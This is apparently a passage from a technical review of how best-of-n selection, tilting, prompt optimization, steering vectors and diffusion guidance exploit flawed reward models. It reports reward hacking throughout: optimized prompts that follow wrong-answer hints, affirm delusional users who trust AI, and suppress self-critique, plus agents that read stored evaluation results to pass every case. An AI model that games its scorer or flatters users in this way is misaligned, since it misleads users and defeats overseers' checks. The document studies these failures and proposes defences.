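They then tried soft best-of-n with 75 candidates, scaling the scores by their typical spread before applying λ. The table compares ordinary best-of-75 with the settings Khattar and colleagues highlight.

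| Fault in the verifier | Best-of-75: safe completion | Best-of-75: violations | Soft selection: λ | Soft selection: safe completion | Soft selection: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in object positions | 44.5% | 9.8% | 2 | 45.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% | 16 | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% | 8 | 52.2% | 7.2% |

No single λ was best for both safe completion and violations under every fault. The improvements are probably overstated, because the researchers tried four values of λ on the same runs that the table reports. Two of the soft results exceed the 49.8% that best-of-75 achieved with a perfect verifier. This could be chance, or it could be because the perfect verifier scores only the next five steps, which makes its score a proxy for finishing the task safely.

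Khattar and colleagues also used Wang and colleagues' calibration method to choose new weights for safety and progress. When the arm responded too strongly, the new weights made little difference across the 57 cases not used for calibration. When the arm responded too weakly, the new weights reduced safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% and increased violations from 3.2% to 5.1%. The calibration data for these two faults came from only three tasks. For the position errors, they calibrated on all 60 cases, and the method gave safety a weight of zero. Safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%.

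## How shifting methods exploit a flawed reward, and which family is safer

Best-of-n can exploit a scorer's mistake only when one of the candidates triggers it. A shifting method can build the exploit into generation, so that almost every answer triggers it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case from a production system. A model reported defects and explained its reasons, a judge model scored the explanations, and a prompt optimizer tried to raise the score. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the optimizer rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

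The judge's verdicts matched the reference labels 80% of the time on the 15 projects used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

### Exploits written into prompts

Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA, the optimizer that revises a prompt after reading scored attempts, on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B attempted the tasks, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote its prompt.

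- **Hinted MMLU** uses multiple-choice questions. Half of them contain a hint toward a wrong answer, such as an answer field in the question's metadata. The proxy rewards the hinted answer on those questions and the correct answer on the rest. The true reward always requires the correct answer.
- **Targeted Sycophancy** has users ask whether a delusional idea is true. Notes on earlier conversations show whether each user trusts AI or is skeptical of it. The proxy rewards agreement with trusting users and a sensible reply to skeptical ones. The true reward requires a sensible reply to everyone.
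- **Word Chain** asks the model to connect two words through common phrases, then list every reason the links might be invalid. The proxy comes from a judge that reads the whole response, so honest self-criticism can lower the score. The true reward averages the quality of the chain, judged without the commentary, and a score for genuine self-criticism.

The table describes the prompts with the highest proxy reward. The hacking rate counts only cases in which the exploit was possible.

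| Task | Hacking rate | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU, six kinds of hint | 94–100% | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 92% | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Word Chain | 92% | 0.63 | 0.24 |

The Hinted MMLU scores imply that the model answered about 80% of the unhinted questions correctly. If it had ignored the hints and kept that accuracy, its true reward would have been about 0.8 and its proxy reward about 0.4, roughly the reverse of what it got by exploiting the hints.

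The prompts in the table are extreme cases, because they all came from runs where the optimizer was instructed to look for reward hacks. Three of the four versions of GEPA included this instruction, which Biddulph and Carroll added because the optimizers seemed reluctant to suggest hacks. Without it, GEPA found the exploit much less often in Targeted Sycophancy and Word Chain, where only one run per task produced a hacking rate above 60%.

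Reinforcement learning also needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls as GEPA to converge, but it was better at raising the proxy. In two of the three tasks, no prompt fully matched the reward it reached.

Optimized prompts stated the exploit more often than trained models' reasoning did. Biddulph and Carroll collected responses that used the exploit, then had a judge model check whether the prompt stated the strategy or, for models trained with reinforcement learning, whether the written reasoning did. In Word Chain, among models that hacked often, the prompts stated the exploit in 93% of cases when the optimizer was told to look for hacks, and in 32% when it wasn't, though the 32% came from a single run. The trained models' reasoning stated it in 1% of cases.

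The gap depends partly on the judge. In Targeted Sycophancy, the trained models that hacked most often revealed the exploit in 45% of cases, but Biddulph and Carroll estimate that a stricter check with Claude Opus 5 would have put this at about 75%. They also chose exploits simple enough for a model to carry out without reasoning, which favors prompts in this comparison. For complex exploits, such as those in hard programming tasks, they expect a prompt to be about as revealing as the reasoning.

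Next, they gave Gemini 3 Pro a description of the specific exploit and had it delete the parts of each prompt that caused the exploit. In Word Chain, this cut the average hacking rate from 47% to 25% and raised the true reward from 0.39 to 0.49. With only a general definition of reward hacking, Gemini reduced the hacking rate to 43% and raised the true reward to 0.41, changes well within the margin of error. It left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" because it lacked the information that every user would ask for a critique. In the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific description.

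Some prompts, mostly ones edited in this way, still encouraged the exploit indirectly. One described the model as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script, which made it copy the script's answer more often. Another told the model to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", and the model supported users' delusions with pseudoscience.

### Is a method that stays close safer?

The usual argument for selection is that it limits how far the output distribution can move from the base model's. Choosing among n samples makes no output more than n times as likely and keeps the KL divergence from the base model at or below ln n. The unaltered model also produced every returned output, so each one should resemble its usual outputs.

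However, an exploit may be close to what the base model already produces. If the base model gives an overrated answer half of the time, picking the higher-scoring of two samples returns it three quarters of the time.

Wahi's five-output example illustrates both arguments. Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, d and e, while proxy B overrates the most common output, a.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B | Prompt feature f |
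|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | −1.0 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2.0 |

The last column shows a simple stand-in for prompt optimization, which multiplies each output's base probability by exp(t × f) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The optimizer can choose only t, between −2 and 2. The next table follows from these definitions, with t positive under proxy A and negative under proxy B.

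| Method | Proxy A: proxy reward | Proxy A: true reward | Proxy B: proxy reward | Proxy B: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Best-of-1024 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Tilt, λ = 2 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Tilt, λ = 6 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
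| Tilt, λ = 20 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Prompt, t = ±1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Prompt, t = ±2 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.04 |

Under proxy A, selecting among eight samples more than doubles the true reward, because they often include the good output c and seldom include e. A far larger set of samples nearly always includes e, so the true reward collapses. Under proxy B, selection lowers the true reward even with only two samples.

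The prompt avoids the worst effects of proxy A only because t is limited. At t = 4, the prompt's true reward would fall to 0.40. The limit doesn't protect against proxy B, because the overrated output is already common.

The methods are easier to compare at the same proxy reward. Best-of-8 has a proxy A reward of 0.776 and a true reward of 0.68. At that proxy reward, the tilt (λ = 5.7) has a true reward of 0.67 and the prompt (t = 1.88) has 0.61. Under proxy B, best-of-2 has a proxy reward of 0.847 and a true reward of 0.18. At that proxy reward, the tilt has a true reward of 0.22 and the prompt only 0.08.

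Selection therefore does best under one proxy, and the tilt does best under the other. The prompt does worst under both because it can move in only one direction. Under proxy B, for example, it cannot favor a without also making c rarer. A prompt feature that separated c from everything else would change the ranking.

### What a limit on distance guarantees

Wahi also proves a general limit on how much extra error a method can exploit. Let the error of an output be its proxy reward minus its true reward, and let M be the difference between the largest and smallest possible errors. Moving from the base model p to a new distribution q changes the average error by at most

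M √(KL(q‖p)/2)

The proof has two steps. If a quantity's values span a range M, its averages under p and q differ by at most M times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities p and q give to any one set of outputs. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(KL/2).

In the example, the errors under proxy B run from −0.05 to 0.90, so M is 0.95. Best-of-2 moves 0.165 nats from the base model. The bound allows the average error to rise by 0.27 at that distance, and the actual rise is 0.23. Under proxy A, M is 1.00 and best-of-8 moves 1.11 nats. The bound allows a rise of 0.75, but the actual rise is 0.10. A small move from the base model can therefore do more damage under one proxy than a larger move does under another.

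The bound adds nothing beyond 2 nats of divergence, because no average can change by more than M. Best-of-n passes 2 nats at 20 samples, according to the usual formula for its divergence. The bound also limits only the error added to the base model's, which already averages 0.44 under proxy B.

The proof isn't specific to selection, so the same guarantee holds for a prompt or a steering vector if the developer measures the KL divergence it causes. Limiting the number of words an optimizer may edit does not provide this guarantee.

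A second small example from Wahi shows that distance alone can't rank methods by how much they exploit a flawed reward. Three outputs are equally likely and all worthless, but the proxy gives one of them a reward of 1 and the others 0. A distribution that gives the overrated output 15% and the others 70% and 15% is 0.280 nats from the base model and has an average proxy reward of 0.15. A distribution that gives the overrated output 40% and the others 33% and 27% is only 0.013 nats away, but its average proxy reward is 0.40. The first distribution is about twenty times as far from the base model but exploits the flaw less, because it shifts probability away from the overrated output. However, an optimizer would never choose it, since its proxy reward is lower than the base model's 0.33. The example shows what is possible at a given distance, but a search for high proxy reward will tend to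 find the harmful directions.

Training experiments also suggest that limiting distance from the original model is a weak safeguard. Liang and colleagues trained image models with and without a penalty on KL divergence. The penalty slowed the rise in reward, but runs with and without it showed similar exploits once they reached similar rewards. For instance, a model rewarded only for including the requested objects tended to leave out the background. Adding a second reward that predicts human preferences produced richer scenes and delayed the problem, but it returned with long enough training. These observations come from looking at images and concern changes to a model's weights, so they are only indirect evidence about guidance or steering.

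### Following a reward model's gradient

Guidance by reward gradient can exploit a reward model in a way that selection can't. The gradient gives a direction for changing every pixel at once, and many tiny changes can add up to a large change in score.

Suppose a reward model has a meaningless component that multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by 0.01 or −0.01 and sums the results. In ordinary images, the pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, so most of these terms cancel and the component has a standard deviation of 1. The best of 1,000 images would gain about 3.2 points from it. A gradient method can instead move every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises the score. That change would be hard to see, but it adds 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10 points.

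An ordinary image scores that high about once in 10^23 draws, so no realistic amount of sampling would produce that score. The shift has a KL divergence of 50 nats, whereas the divergence from selecting among 1,000 images cannot exceed 6.9. Real pixels are not independent, and a diffusion model's own denoising steps partly undo unnatural changes, so the effect should be smaller in practice.

Adversarial attacks on classifiers follow gradients in the same way. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) proves that guidance is more sensitive to misleading gradients when it uses an off-the-shelf network that was not trained on noisy images. *NatADiff* (2025) deliberately exploits this weakness by guiding a diffusion model with gradients from the image classifier ResNet-50 to produce images that classifiers mislabel. Its success rate rises with guidance strength.

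Classifier-free guidance avoids this particular problem because, as Ho and Salimans argue, its steps do not resemble a classifier's gradient.

Other methods use the reward model's scores without its gradient. *CoDe* (2025) selects among candidates after each block of denoising steps and presents this as a way to avoid reward hacking. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* denoises several images together. At chosen steps, it scores the clean estimate of each image and pulls the other images toward the one with the highest score, by adding

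(best clean estimate − own clean estimate) / σ_t²

to each image's score function, where σ_t is the noise level. Because the pull points toward another image from the same model, it cannot target individual pixels the way a gradient can. Both methods still favor whatever the reward model overrates, so they remain exposed to any flaw that natural images can trigger.

Guidance can produce an unnatural image even when the reward model is not at fault. Dandapanthula and Boffi prompted FLUX.1 for an image of a dull, washed-out Indian market while rewarding resemblance to a vibrant one. Guidance brightened the lamps but left the rest of the scene washed out. Dandapanthula and Boffi attribute failures of this kind largely to estimating the correction from too few simulated endings, and their damped version of guidance improved brightness and color more evenly.

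### Comparing the families at equal proxy reward

To find out which family is safer in practice, researchers would need to tune guidance and selection on the same model until both reached the same proxy reward, then compare the true reward. None of these image experiments does this. Liang and colleagues compare guidance, best-of-n and SMC only on the reward the methods optimized. Dandapanthula and Boffi's scores for a readable neon sign also come from the reward being optimized.

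Without such a test, the arguments and worked examples support only a conditional answer. Selection with a small n is safer when the scorer overrates only outputs that are rare under the base model, or so unnatural that the model would almost never produce them. It has no such advantage when the base model often produces the overrated output. A developer can check this before choosing a method by drawing ordinary samples, scoring them and reading the top scorers. About 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of catching an exploit that occurs once in 1,000 outputs, and only the few with the highest scores need a careful reading.

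### What developers can inspect and undo

The families also differ in how easily a developer can find and remove an exploit. An optimized prompt is the easiest to review, since one person can read all of it. Biddulph and Carroll were able to cut long prompts to less than half their length while keeping 95% of the reward and the text that states the exploit. A developer can also compare versions, delete a single instruction or restore an earlier prompt. Wahi cautions that readable text does not make the resulting behavior predictable, so a developer still has to test the edited prompt.

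Unlike a prompt, a steering vector contains no sentence that a developer could delete to remove an exploit. Setting the vector's strength to zero removes the exploit immediately, but also removes whatever the vector did well. A vector computed as a difference of means is probably less exposed to a flawed score than one trained directly on it, because the developer uses the score only to choose a layer and a strength, whereas training uses it to adjust thousands of numbers.

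Guidance produces only images for a developer to review. If the sampler is deterministic, the developer can rerun it from the same starting noise without the reward gradient and compare the two images to see what the reward changed.

If a best-of-n system stores every candidate and its score, the developer can look up how often an exploit appeared and how often it was selected. After repairing the scorer, they can select again from the stored candidates without generating new ones. The records don't show what the exploit is, so someone has to notice what the selected candidates have in common.

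Some exploits depend on neither the prompt nor the pool. In early tests of Wahi's system, agents could open files containing the results of earlier evaluations. Runs that exploited these files passed all 47 contract-analysis cases, compared with 68.1% in clean runs. Blocking access to the files removes this exploit for every method. Wahi also adds test cases whose official answer is deliberately wrong. Passing one triggers an investigation, because the system may have seen the answer key.

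Undoing a method does not remove the answers already produced with it. If a developer has trained a new model on those answers, the exploit may remain in the new model's weights, and nobody can identify it by reading them.

Combining the families can also make an exploit much more common than either would alone. Suppose 0.1% of the base model's answers trigger a flaw that gives them the top score. Best-of-16 returns such an answer 1.6% of the time. If an optimized prompt raises the 0.1% to 5%, best-of-16 with that prompt returns one 56% of the time. The limit of ln n nats still holds, but only for the distance from the prompted model. The developer may never have measured how far the prompt moved that model from the original.
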